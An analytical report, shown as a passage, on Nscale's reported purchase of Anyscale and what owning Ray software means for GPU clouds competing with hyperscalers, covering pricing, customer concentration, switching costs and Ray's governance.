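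CoreWeave raised prices again in July, by about 25% across its products. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Michael Intrator said that the newest chips were renting at record prices, and older chips for at least as much as they had "years ago". Managers have an interest in telling investors this, but the October transaction price for the H100 is consistent with his claim. It was close to the 2025 price, although the chip was more than a year older and Nvidia had released faster ones.

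Chips can be a commodity even when they are expensive, as oil is when its price doubles. The 2026 prices show only that GPU clouds faced little price competition that year. Nscale's purchase of Anyscale is better understood as protection against a future glut of chips, which could arrive around the time Nscale's own big data centres open.

It is unclear how well the software would protect Nscale against falling chip prices. Suppose chips become plentiful and the insurer from the earlier examples can rent from Nscale at $2.50 an hour or from a rival at $2.00. If Anyscale's service works equally well on both, the insurer can use it and still rent from the rival. The software protects Nscale's price only if it works better on Nscale's machines, or if Nscale offers the software and chips together for less than they would cost separately.

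### Do software margins make up for small sales?

Selling another copy of a software product costs very little compared with buying another chip to rent out. CoreWeave told analysts that its services for AI developers have higher margins than its core cloud, but did not say how much higher.

CoreWeave said its software, storage, networking and ordinary processors were together bringing in more than $400 million a year by the end of June. That was about 4% of its total revenue, which was equivalent to about $10.3 billion a year that quarter, and software made up only part of that 4%.

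The managed service for running models has grown faster. CoreWeave said its signed business had gone from $1 million a year to more than $100 million within a few months of launch, and forecast at least $250 million by the end of 2026. Customers clearly want the service, but their payments also cover the chips that run the models, so it doesn't have the margins of a pure software product.

The service also competes with CoreWeave's main business for the same chips. Suppose a GPU can either be rented out for $2.50 an hour or run a model that produces up to five million tokens an hour, sold at $1 per million. Running the model brings in $5 an hour if requests keep the chip fully busy, but only $2 if the chip is 40% busy, which is less than CoreWeave would get by renting it out. Intrator said a lack of capacity was the only thing limiting the service's growth.

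Meanwhile, margins on renting out chips were improving even without software. CoreWeave expected the contracts it signed in the second quarter to have margins 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those of recent quarters.

Higher margins alone would justify the reported $1.65 billion price only if Nscale sold a lot of software. At the 10% annual return used earlier for IREN, Anyscale would have to earn $165 million a year. With a hypothetical 30% profit margin, that would take $550 million in annual revenue, more than the $400 million figure for all of CoreWeave's extra services. Anyscale might reach that if it kept growing quickly.

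### Nscale's two large customers

Nscale had $103.4 billion of contracted value on 31 August 2026. Rijo reports that up to $88.4 billion of it, or about 85%, came from Microsoft and Anthropic.

Anthropic's six-year contract, worth up to $44.6 billion, makes up 43% of the total. The contract covers about 460 megawatts in West Virginia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). Nscale will fill the first of three buildings there with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which should start coming online in late 2027. The full campus and its power plant would cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips.

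Other companies were interested in the site before Anthropic. Microsoft signed a letter of intent in March and withdrew in the summer, during a review of its data centres. Google also turned the capacity down after examining its capital spending, according to a Semafor report cited in The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). If those reasons are right, better software wouldn't have changed either decision.

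Customers of this size mostly bring their own software. Anthropic employs engineers to run the systems that train its models. Microsoft operates its own cloud and sells orchestration software to other companies. Either might use Ray, as Microsoft did for its MAI models, but both have enough engineers to run the free version without paying Anyscale.

Nscale therefore can't expect to sell much of Anyscale's service to the two customers behind most of its contracts. It has good reason to look for others, because losing either one would remove a large part of its future revenue. Anyscale brings relationships with companies such as Coinbase and Runway, which Patience thinks will give Nscale credibility beyond its current customers.

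The difficulty is that customers like the insurer are small. If the insurer reserves 64 GPUs at $2.50 an hour each, it pays about $1.4 million a year. Anthropic's contract averages about $7.4 billion a year, so Nscale would need roughly 5,300 such customers to match it. A thousand of them would bring in $7 billion over five years, about 7% of Nscale's current contracted value. That would be valuable and would spread the risk a little, but Nscale would still depend on Microsoft and Anthropic.

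Small customers can also grow. CoreWeave says its developer services attract a broader range of companies than its core cloud, and that these developers will later become infrastructure customers. This is plausible, because a team that tracks its experiments with a cloud's tools already has an account and a contact there. But CoreWeave didn't say how many of them had gone on to rent chips, and many of these companies will already have contracts with Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

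Figure AI, which develops humanoid robots, falls between the insurer and Anthropic. In August it agreed to rent up to 100,000 GPUs from Nscale. A robotics company has a lot of video to process and models to train, which suits Anyscale well. But Deutscher (2026) reports in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* that Nscale is taking a stake in Figure AI as part of the agreement. That investment makes the contract weaker evidence that other companies would sign up on normal terms.

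Nscale also needs chips to rent to these new customers. It had deployed only about 25,000 GPUs by September, in Ireland, Norway and Portugal. It counted 461,000 as active or contracted, but most of those are for data centres it hasn't finished. An Anyscale customer who wanted several thousand GPUs from Nscale might have to wait.

### Who gains when chips are busier?

A GPU cloud pays for its chips whether or not anyone rents them, so renting them out for more of the time can raise profits sharply. The profit on each GPU for every hour of the year is:

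profit = (rental price × share of hours rented) − cost

Suppose a GPU costs $2.00 an hour to own and run, and rents for $2.50. The cloud provider breaks even when it rents the chip out 80% of the time.

| Share of hours rented | Profit per GPU-hour | Yearly profit on 10,000 GPUs | Yearly profit on 50,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | $0.25 | $21.9 million | $109.5 million |
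| 100% | $0.50 | $43.8 million | $219 million |

If Anyscale's software raised the share of GPUs in use from 80% to 90% across 50,000 GPUs, Nscale would gain $109.5 million a year and take about 15 years to recover a $1.65 billion price. That is much longer than most AI chips stay in use. With the 25,000 GPUs Nscale had deployed by September, it would take 30 years. Even $109.5 million a year is less than the $165 million that Nscale's investors would want annually at a 10% return, so on those terms fuller use alone would never pay for the purchase.

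The result depends heavily on the number of chips. With 461,000 GPUs, the same improvement would be worth about $1 billion a year and cover the purchase price in less than two years. The rental price matters less. At October's transaction price of $2.74, payback on 50,000 GPUs would still take almost 14 years.

But Nscale probably can't get this gain on most of its chips. Take-or-pay customers already pay for 100% of the hours they reserve, and better software can't raise that number. A sold-out cloud has the same problem even without long contracts, and CoreWeave says several customers want every GPU it brings online.

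Ray mainly improves a different number, which is how busy a chip is during the hours that a customer has paid for. In the insurer's 64-GPU reinforcement-learning job, overlapping the steps cut each round from 100 seconds to 60. What this is worth to the cloud depends on how the insurer pays:

- If the insurer has reserved the GPUs for a year, it pays the same $1.4 million and gets about two-thirds more training done. The whole gain goes to the insurer.
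- If it rents by the hour, a job that took 100 hours and cost $16,000 now takes 60 hours and costs $9,600. The cloud loses $6,400 unless another customer rents the freed hours or the insurer trains more.
- If it pays a fixed price for each finished training run, the cloud needs fewer chips for the job and can keep the saving.

Buying Anyscale could help Nscale, which sells computing, even though Anyscale's main selling point is that it cuts customers' computing costs. Customers often use more of something when it gets cheaper, so an insurer, for example, might train a second model. A customer that gets more from its chips might also accept a higher price when it renews its contract. Nscale could charge a fee for the software as well, but then its gain would come from the fee, and fuller use of the chips would only be the reason customers are willing to pay it.

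A GPU cloud benefits most directly from the third arrangement, which explains why CoreWeave sells serverless training and charges by the token. Nscale could build similar services with Anyscale's software, but it would first have to set aside chips that it could otherwise rent out under long contracts.

### Engineers and joint design

Few people have experience running one AI job reliably across thousands of GPUs, and Anyscale's staff include the developers who created Ray. Nscale could try to hire such people one at a time, but it would be competing with AI labs and hyperscalers. Buying Anyscale gives it a team that already works together and has a product with paying customers.

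Buying Anyscale is an expensive way to hire. If all 200 employees earned $300,000 a year, $1.65 billion would cover their pay for more than 27 years. At $1 million each, it would cover about eight. Nscale still has to pay their salaries after the purchase, and some of the 200 work in sales or support. The price makes sense only if Nscale also values Anyscale's existing business, or the years it would save by not building something similar.

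Anyscale's engineers account for much of its value, and they can also leave. The first thing Patience says to watch is whether the team, including Ray's main developers, stays together. Buyers usually address this risk by paying part of the price in shares that employees receive only if they stay. Nscale hasn't said whether it will do this.

Melkote's main argument is for joint design, which could help in practical ways. Nvidia's largest Vera Rubin systems connect 72 GPUs in one rack over very fast links, so the insurer's 64-GPU job would fit in one rack. Without information about which GPUs share a rack, Ray might split the 24 that update the model across two, and they would have to exchange results over a slower network after every step. Nscale could supply a map of its racks so that Ray keeps the group together.

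Nscale could also pass early warnings of failure to Ray. Its monitoring software might detect that a GPU is overheating or making memory errors, and the training program could then save a checkpoint before the chip failed. On a job with 10,000 GPUs and hourly checkpoints, this would prevent the loss of up to 10,000 GPU-hours, worth $25,000 at $2.50 each.

These improvements are possible, but a cloud doesn't always need to own the software to get them. Google Cloud worked with Anyscale on its Kubernetes service without buying the company. Ownership mainly lets Nscale tell Anyscale's engineers to work on its racks first, whereas a partner has to persuade them. That control is worth more to Nscale than to Google, because a software supplier would normally give a small cloud low priority.

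There is little evidence yet of how large the benefits are. Nscale and Anyscale gave no measurements when they announced the deal. CoreWeave cites an estimate by the research firm Signal65 that customers' total costs are up to 47% lower on CoreWeave than on the average hyperscaler. That figure is a best case, and it compares whole platforms, including chip prices. A more useful test would run the same training job with Anyscale's software on Nscale's machines and on a rival's machines with the same chips.

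### A better story for investors

Investors often pay more for software revenue than for rental revenue, which matters to a company about to list its shares. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* describes vertical integration as Nscale's case for a premium over its rivals, since the company has power, buildings, chips and now software.

If owning Anyscale added more than $1.65 billion to Nscale's value, or about 11% of the March valuation, existing shareholders would gain even before the software earned anything. The gain would last only if the business later earned enough to justify the higher value.

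A high valuation also makes some of Nscale's financing cheaper. Investors in its convertible round get their shares at a discount to the listing price. Under the terms The Next Web reported in September, the discount shrinks as Nscale's valuation rises, up to $30 billion. If the discount fell from 25% to 15%, for example, investors who had put in $1.5 billion would get shares worth $1.76 billion instead of $2 billion, and the other shareholders would keep the difference.

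However, software contributes almost nothing to the numbers Nscale showed those investors. The company said it could produce about $18.1 billion in annual revenue and $13.6 billion in adjusted earnings, and called the figures illustrative. Its contracts would provide that much revenue each year for 5.7 years without any software sales. If Anyscale brought in a hypothetical $100 million a year, it would add about half a percent to annual revenue.

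Adjusted earnings of $13.6 billion would be 75% of revenue, a margin like a software company's. But adjusted earnings usually leave out depreciation and interest, which are among the largest costs of a business that borrows to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. To an investor who included those costs, the company's finances would look much more like a landlord's.

Investors so far don't seem willing to pay much extra for the software, since they reportedly suggested valuations well below what Nscale's managers had hoped for. But falling AI shares and Nscale's construction problems could explain much of that gap, so it is weak evidence of what investors think of Anyscale.

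## Does owning software help GPU clouds compete with hyperscalers?

Owning software helps GPU clouds compete for customers that build their own AI models and can move their data easily. It helps much less with businesses that already keep their records with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Those three sell far more than chips and AI tools, and they have much more money to spend. Nscale also depends on Microsoft for a large part of its future revenue.

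### Market share and spending

Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

| Company | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth over a year | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46 billion | 39% | 26% |
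| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | 19% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | 16% |
| CoreWeave | $3.66 billion | 168% | 2% |

The three hyperscalers had 61% of the market, down from 62% a year earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* puts their share at 65%. Nscale's revenue of about $167 million would be 0.1% of the market. CoreWeave is growing faster than any hyperscaler, but AWS added $13 billion to its quarterly revenue in a year, more than three times CoreWeave's total.

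GPU clouds probably have a larger share of AI computing than of cloud computing as a whole, though the available figures allow only a rough estimate. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) estimates that GPU clouds earned $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That was about 8% of the whole cloud market, which was worth $119 billion that quarter according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. If AI made up half of that market, GPU clouds had about 15% of AI computing; if it made up a third, they had about 23%. Both estimates overstate their sales to final customers, because hyperscalers pay to use some of the GPU clouds' chips and then rent them out again.

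Nvidia's sales suggest a higher share for GPU clouds. In its latest quarter, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre equipment, while GPU clouds and AI labs bought $47.5 billion, or 44% of the combined total (Tunguz, 2026, *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*). But some of those labs buy chips for their own use, and hyperscalers also run AI on chips they design themselves.

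Forecasts differ too much to be a good guide. The research firm Gartner expects GPU clouds to take 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, according to *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market* (Gibson, 2026). That would be about $53 billion. Synergy's forecast of almost $400 billion in 2031, with 58% annual growth, implies about $250 billion in 2030, so the two firms must be counting different things.

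Hyperscalers have a much clearer lead in spending. In 2026, Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Together they spend about $1.6 billion a day, which is close to the reported price of Anyscale. These totals include spending outside the cloud business, such as on Amazon's warehouses, but AWS alone spent $51.1 billion in the third quarter, more than the $47 billion that the chips for Nscale's whole West Virginia campus would cost.

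This spending strains even hyperscalers. Amazon's free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion in a year, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. But Amazon can borrow against a large and varied business, while investors recently asked for yields above 16% on some of CoreWeave's bonds.

### What does a business customer get?

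The table compares the hyperscalers' main services with those of the two GPU clouds. The Nscale column shows what Nscale could offer once it owns Anyscale and makes Anyscale's software available on its own cloud.

| Layer or service | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Nscale with Anyscale | CoreWeave with Weights and Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia's and their own | Mostly Nvidia's | Nvidia's |
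| Data | Databases, storage and analysis tools for the whole business | Storage for AI jobs, and Ray Data for preparing files | Storage for AI jobs |
| Orchestration | Managed Kubernetes | Managed Kubernetes and Slurm | Managed Kubernetes, with Slurm on top |
| Distributed computing | Managed Spark, free Ray or Anyscale | Anyscale | Free Ray, which the customer runs |
| Training and serving | Managed services for open models and leading closed ones | Anyscale's tools for open models and the customer's own | Serverless and dedicated services for open models and the customer's own |
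| Experiment tracking | Built-in trackers | The customer adds a tracker | Weights and Biases |
| Security | One set of permissions for AI and all other services | Permissions for the AI platform | Permissions for the AI platform |
| Sales | Large sales forces with existing business customers | Anyscale's staff and customers, and Nscale's own | Its own staff, and the customers of the companies it bought |

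The GPU clouds compare well with hyperscalers in the middle rows of the table, from orchestration to experiment tracking, though each lacks something the other has. An engineer training a model might well prefer their tools, which are built around that work. Their bigger disadvantages are in data, security and sales, where buying Anyscale or Weights and Biases makes little difference.

The hyperscalers' largest advantage is probably that they already store customers' data. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples keeps its policies, payments and customer records on AWS, and its agent needs all three to answer a claim. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who spend more on AI also use more of AWS's ordinary computing, storage and networking. Amazon can therefore accept a lower profit on AI and still earn more from the customer overall,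 while Nscale has little besides AI to sell.

The insurer's agent could still run on another cloud. If it looks up five records for each letter and each lookup takes an extra 20 milliseconds, the letter takes a tenth of a second longer, which no customer would notice. Permissions are a bigger problem. The insurer may let claims clerks see payments but not medical records, and it would have to recreate those rules on the new cloud and check that they work. Anyscale's software can run inside a customer's own AWS account, so the insurer could use it there and keep the existing rules.

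Some businesses don't need to train a model. A company that wants Google's Gemini models, for example, can buy access through its Google Cloud account without renting a GPU. GPU clouds mostly serve open models, which suit customers that want to change the model or control where it runs.

Selling to businesses also takes a lot of people. CIO Dive notes that GPU clouds face fierce competition and need to push further into this market. *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026) describes how Nebius and Vultr work with resellers, which already sell technology to businesses. One reseller says it might earn 5% on a $45 million contract. On the insurer's contract of about $1.4 million a year, 5% would be $70,000, much less than the cost of a full-time salesperson.

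Location also affects how well GPU clouds compete with hyperscalers. *Global cloud availability sets neocloud platforms apart* (Stevens, 2026) contrasts business platforms available around the world with isolated "GPU islands". In September, Nscale had working GPUs in only three countries. A bank with offices in Singapore and Brazil would have had no Nscale GPUs near either office.

But a smaller, local provider can have an advantage in data sovereignty, meaning control over which country's laws apply to data. Gartner sees this as a reason to choose some GPU clouds. A Norwegian hospital, for example, might prefer a British company's data centre in Norway to an American hyperscaler. It would still have to check where Anyscale's management software runs, since Anyscale is an American company. Hyperscalers are launching their own sovereign services in response to this demand.

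Hyperscalers could lower their costs by using their own chips, such as Amazon's Trainium, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Microsoft's Maia. They avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin on these chips and have an alternative when Nvidia's chips run short. Google has also begun selling TPU systems to other companies, so GPU clouds may be able to buy TPUs too.

Nvidia has a reason to support GPU clouds, because they buy its chips and don't design competing ones. But Tunguz reports that Nvidia recently tightened their financing terms, and the share of its sales going to GPU clouds and labs fell from 45.3% to 44.1%. Owning software can't replace that kind of support for a company that still has to buy tens of billions of dollars of chips.

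### Microsoft as customer and competitor

Hyperscalers rent chips from GPU clouds when they can't build data centres fast enough. Microsoft's contract with IREN is worth $9.7 billion, and its contracts with Nscale are worth up to about $43.8 billion, or 42% of Nscale's total contracted value at the end of August. The Nscale figure is calculated by subtracting Anthropic's contract from the $88.4 billion that Microsoft and Anthropic account for together.

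The IREN contract is worth less than 6% of Microsoft's planned capital spending for 2026 alone, but it makes up almost half of IREN's contracted value. Losing it would therefore hurt IREN much more than it would hurt Microsoft.

These contracts also limit how much the companies compete. Suppose Nscale rents GPUs to Microsoft for $2.50 per GPU-hour, and Microsoft adds its software and support and charges the insurer $4.00. Nscale could offer the insurer the same GPUs directly for $3.25, which would save the insurer 75 cents per GPU-hour and earn Nscale 75 cents more. On 64 GPUs running all year, Nscale would earn about $420,000 more.

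But Nscale would have to find the insurer, support it and accept the risk that it leaves. One support engineer's salary could use up most of the extra revenue. Anyscale makes direct sales more practical because it already has software and support staff that can serve many small customers at once. However, once Microsoft reserves a GPU, Nscale can't rent it to the insurer or otherwise use it to compete with Azure.

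In autumn 2026, Microsoft became less willing to rely on GPU clouds. By early November it had left three Nscale projects because of construction delays and rising costs, according to 格隆汇's *微软已退出三个Nscale项目* (2026). One was probably the planned data centre in Essex. Dina's *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (2026) mentions delays in connecting that site to the electricity grid.

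On 4 November, the chief executive of Aker, one of Nscale's main investors, tried to reassure shareholders by calling the lost Microsoft business a "minor contract", according to Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026). A much larger loss became public the next day, when news broke that Microsoft would not use an option to more than double its deal with Nscale in Texas (Scott, *Microsoft (NASDAQ*, 2026). The expansion could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026), citing an anonymous Reuters source.

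Microsoft is dropping projects it considers risky, including some data centres linked to the GPU clouds IREN, Nebius or Nscale, and is weighing whether to sign new agreements, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026). IREN's Texas data centre may be weeks or months late. IREN has also moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualised AI revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

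The delays also hurt Microsoft, which cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because GPU clouds delivered capacity late, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft therefore still needs outside capacity, but it can be choosier about who provides it. Anyscale's software would not have sped up construction of Nscale's data centres. It could help Nscale find other customers for capacity that Microsoft turns down, though those customers would have to be very large to fill a site meant for a hyperscaler.

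### Selling Anyscale on rival clouds

Anyscale's customers can already run its software on all three hyperscalers, but each has a different arrangement with Anyscale:

- **Microsoft Azure:** In November 2025, Microsoft announced a version of Anyscale that customers could set up and pay for through Azure, as they would one of Microsoft's own services. It was in private preview at the time.
- **Google Cloud:** Google worked with Anyscale to connect the company's faster version of Ray to Google's managed Kubernetes service. Google has also sold a managed Ray service of its own.
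- **AWS:** Customers can buy Anyscale through Amazon's online marketplace and run it in their own AWS accounts.

If the deal closes, Microsoft will be selling software that belongs to Nscale, a supplier and competitor. That isn't unusual in cloud computing, but it gives Microsoft less reason to promote Anyscale. Azure's salespeople might recommend another product to a customer who could later move to Nscale.

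Anyscale says its paid service will stay available on the major clouds after the sale, according to btw.media, which says that promise conflicts with Nscale's plan to own every layer. It is unclear whether Amazon, Microsoft or Google has changed its terms with Anyscale since July. They could keep selling the product but stop developing it with Anyscale. Patience lists this as something to watch.

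Nscale has good reason to keep these arrangements going. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Agrees to Buy Anyscale in Push Into AI Software* reports that Anyscale designed its platform to manage work across different clouds. If the platform stopped doing that, most of its customers would have to change clouds to keep using it, and many would probably switch to free Ray instead.

### Can open-source software give Nscale an advantage?

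The main objection to the deal, which Patience raises, is that Nscale's rivals can use Ray too. The insurer can run free Ray on AWS today, or buy Anyscale's service there, without renting any GPUs from Nscale.

If Anyscale's paid runtime is better than free Ray, that helps Nscale earn software fees. But it doesn't make Nscale's chips more attractive than Amazon's as long as Nscale also sells the runtime on AWS.

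Tighter integration is a better reply, because other clouds would not automatically get the same benefit. Suppose Nscale and Anyscale design their systems together so well that the insurer's jobs need 10% fewer GPU-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the insurer would save about $140,000 a year on its 64 GPUs. But if AWS charged $4.00 an hour for the same chips, paying $2.50 instead would save the insurer about $840,000 a year, six times as much as the integration.

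The integration could still matter when prices are similar, or on jobs with thousands of GPUs, where failures are more frequent. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google can make similar improvements on their own clouds, because they know their machines as well as Nscale knows its own, and Ray is open source.

The engineers may therefore be Nscale's strongest advantage. Rivals can copy a feature in the free version of Ray as soon as it appears, but the judgement of people who have spent years fixing Ray's failures may be harder to copy. If Anyscale's team regularly made improvements six months before anyone else, Nscale could stay ahead even though each improvement eventually spread. This depends on the engineers staying and on Nscale giving them enough chips and freedom.

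CoreWeave's position is somewhat different because the main Weights and Biases service is proprietary, so a rival can't run a copy. But free trackers such as MLflow do much of the same work, and Weights and Biases also works with other clouds. CoreWeave's advantage comes more from habit, since a team with thousands of runs recorded in the tracker has a reason to keep using it. That gives CoreWeave a regular chance to sell the team computing, though the team can still buy it elsewhere.

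### What does it cost to switch?

Customers who want to leave a hyperscaler often worry about the fees clouds charge for moving data out. The table shows the cost of copying data from AWS to a GPU cloud for the insurer and for a robotics company with a lot of video. It uses hypothetical prices of nine cents per gigabyte for the transfer, $20 per terabyte per month for storage and $2.50 per GPU-hour.

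| | Insurer | Robotics company |
|---|---|---|
| Data to copy | 10 terabytes | 5,000 terabytes |
| One-off transfer fee | $900 | $450,000 |
| Time at 10 gigabits per second | About 2 hours | About 46 days |
| Storing a second copy for a year | $2,400 | $1.2 million |
| Renting GPUs for a year | $1.4 million for 64 | $21.9 million for 1,000 |

The insurer's transfer fee equals the cost of about six hours of training, so it shouldn't affect the decision. The robotics company's fee is about 2% of its yearly GPU bill. The six and a half weeks of copying and the second set of storage bills would be bigger problems. The company should also avoid reading the video from AWS every time it trains a model, since 20 passes through the data would cost $9 million in fees.

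Since 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have waived these fees for customers who leave altogether. That doesn't help a company that wants to keep its records on AWS and rent GPUs from Nscale, which is probably the more common case.

Existing contracts can cost much more. Large businesses often promise to spend a minimum amount with a hyperscaler in return for a discount. Suppose the insurer still has $1 million of its yearly AWS commitment to spend. Renting 64 GPUs from AWS for a year at $4.00 an hour each would cost $2.24 million, but the insurer owes $1 million of that anyway, so the extra cost is $1.24 million. Renting them from Nscale at $2.50 would cost $1.4 million. AWS is cheaper for this customer even though its hourly price is 60% higher.

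Moving to the new cloud would add $150,000 in salaries if it took three engineers, each earning $300,000 a year, two months. Security staff must also approve the new supplier, which can take months in a regulated business. Ray reduces some of the work because the same code can run on both clouds. But it doesn't move databases, permissions or monitoring, and the insurer would need engineers who understand both systems.

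### Which customers have a reason to choose differently?

Anyscale's existing customers would benefit first once its software runs on Nscale's cloud, because they could easily try a job there. Even a customer who never moves could use Nscale's price to bargain with Amazon. The benefit will be small if Nscale has no spare GPUs, or if Anyscale's best features reach Nscale's cloud late.

Young companies that train their own models also have more reason to consider a GPU cloud, because they may have few old databases to move and no spending commitment to a hyperscaler. CoreWeave can now offer such a company an experiment tracker, tools for reinforcement learning and a way to serve the finished model, so the company needs fewer engineers to connect separate products. Nscale could become attractive to companies that process a lot of images or video, because Anyscale's published tests show the largest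 gains on that work.

Anyscale's software could turn Nscale from a supplier of chips into a usable alternative to a hyperscaler for European organisations that must keep control of their data. It would mainly help those that want to train or adapt models and that have someone to manage the rest of their systems.

The purchases change much less for the insurer. It can get Anyscale or Weights and Biases without leaving AWS, where it already has its records, permissions and contract. It should consider Nscale for a large training job if the chips are much cheaper, but the software alone isn't enough reason to move. The largest AI labs and the hyperscalers will keep choosing GPU clouds on price, power and delivery dates.

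Any customer signing a long contract also takes the risk that the supplier will go out of business. The research firm GlobalData expects software tools to help GPU clouds stand out, but thinks those without strong financial backing will have to merge or find a buyer, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). Nscale's openness makes it easy for customers to leave, but it could also help attract them, because a company that used Ray and kept copies of its data and checkpoints elsewhere could restart its work on another cloud if Nscale ran into trouble.

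## Who controls shared AI software when its developers change employer?

If the sale closes, Nscale will employ many of the people who write and approve Ray's code. It will be able to decide which work its engineers do first and which improvements it keeps for paying customers, but it won't own Ray or be able to withdraw the free version. Nvidia has less influence over Ray than Nscale would, but more over the AI software stack as a whole, because it sells the chips, employs the maintainers of Slurm and helps finance several GPU clouds.

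Control of an open-source project comes from its licence, its name and formal rules, the people who do the work, and any paid service built on the free code. Anyscale's paid service is the simplest case because Nscale would own it outright and could change its price, features and supported clouds, subject to customers' contracts.

### The licence

Ray uses the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone copy the code, change it and sell the result, provided they keep the legal notices. Nobody can revoke this permission for versions already released. If Nscale stopped all work on the free version of Ray, the insurer in the earlier examples could keep running its current version and pay someone else to fix it.

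Under Ray's *Governance* rules, contributors keep the copyright in what they write. This makes it harder for one company to put the project under stricter terms than if it owned all the code. Ray's lead maintainers may approve exceptions to the Apache licence, but only for another open licence.

However, the Apache licence doesn't require a company to share its improvements. Anyscale already sells a closed, faster version of Ray, and Nscale could put all its best new work into that version.

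### The name and the formal rules

Anyscale controlled Ray until 22 October 2025, when the project moved to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. In *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation*, Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica (2025) linked the move to the growth of Ray's contributor community. They also expected every layer of AI infrastructure software to end up with an open-source standard, and wanted Ray to be one of those standards. The transfer helps because companies are more willing to build on software that a competitor doesn't own. In Ray's announcement, Joe Spisak of Meta, who sits on the foundation's board, called the foundation a "neutral home".

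LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company, sets the rules for using Ray's trademarks. If Nscale didn't want to follow the project's rules, it would probably have to start a separate version under a new name, as any of its rivals would.

According to TFiR, the PyTorch Foundation gives its projects advice, testing systems and computing donated by hyperscalers. Luca Antiga of Lightning AI chaired the foundation's technical advisory council when Ray joined. Lightning has since merged with a GPU cloud, so it, like Nscale, has interests in both GPU clouds and the foundation's software.

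Ray's technical steering committee decides what the software should become. In March 2026 it had six members, according to Ray's *People*: Robert Nishihara, Philipp Moritz, Ion Stoica, Edward Oakes, Richard Liaw and Stephanie Wang. The first three founded Anyscale and are Ray's lead maintainers, who settle disputes. Oakes and Liaw work at Anyscale too. Wang, who helped create Ray, is a professor at the University of Washington.

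| Decision | Votes needed with six members |
|---|---|
| Settle a dispute over Ray's direction | Two of the three lead maintainers |
| Appoint a committer, who can approve code | Five of six |
| Add or remove a committee member | Five of six, including two lead maintainers |
| Change the charter | Five of six, including two lead maintainers, plus LF Projects' approval |

Larger decisions require more than 67% of the vote, which means five of the six votes, since four would be 66.7%. Anyscale's founders and employees hold five. They would still have enough votes if a seventh member joined from outside, because five of seven is 71%.

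Nscale can't cast these votes itself, though. Stoica is also a professor at Berkeley, so he doesn't depend on Nscale for a job. Together, he and Wang could block a new committee member or a change to the charter, but they couldn't win a dispute over Ray's direction, because Nishihara and Moritz are a majority of the lead maintainers.

Members also hold their seats as individuals. If Oakes left for Google, he would keep his seat unless all five other members voted to remove him. If many engineers left after the sale, Nscale would therefore lose formal influence as well as expertise.

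### Who writes the code?

Ray has a large and growing group of contributors. Ecosyste.ms, which collects statistics on open-source projects, counted 5,162 commits (saved changes to the code) by 401 people in the year to spring 2026. Open Hub found 417 contributors over about the same period, up from 262 a year earlier.

Neither gives a breakdown by employer, so Anyscale's share has to be estimated from smaller samples. Some developers sign changes with an Anyscale email address or use an account name ending in "-anyscale", and others are known to work there.

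| Sample | Total | Linked to Anyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to the folder that holds Ray's code-review rules, from the transfer to March 2026 | 14 | 13 |
| Latest commits to the whole project on 9 May 2026 | 10 | At least 7 |
| People thanked in the April 2026 release | 130 | At least 16 |

The first row comes from Ray's commit history. A Microsoft engineer made the one commit with no link to Anyscale. Staff tend to do this kind of routine maintenance, so the row probably overstates Anyscale's share of the code overall.

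The second row comes from RepoPilot's *ray-project/ray* (2026), an automated summary. Even if the ten commits were a random sample, a result of seven in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Anyscale probably writes most of Ray, but ten commits are too few to give a precise figure.

The third row, from Ray's release notes, counts each contributor once, whether they wrote two lines or a whole feature. According to the Ecosyste.ms figures, 30 of Ray's 1,423 contributors have made 56% of all its commits. Many of those 30 have worked at Anyscale.

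A committer has to approve each change to Ray's code, and the project listed 63 committers in March. Committers keep their status when they change jobs, so an engineer who left Anyscale for Amazon could still approve changes to Ray. They lose it after 12 months in which they neither write nor review a merged change. One of the listed committers, Simon Mo, now runs Inferact, a company built around vLLM.

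Anyscale also has a less visible kind of control over Ray, because it receives the project's security reports. In May 2026, people who found a flaw were supposed to report it to an Anyscale email address. After the sale, a subsidiary of Nscale would learn about flaws before Amazon or Google, unless the project switched to a foundation address.

### What could Nscale change?

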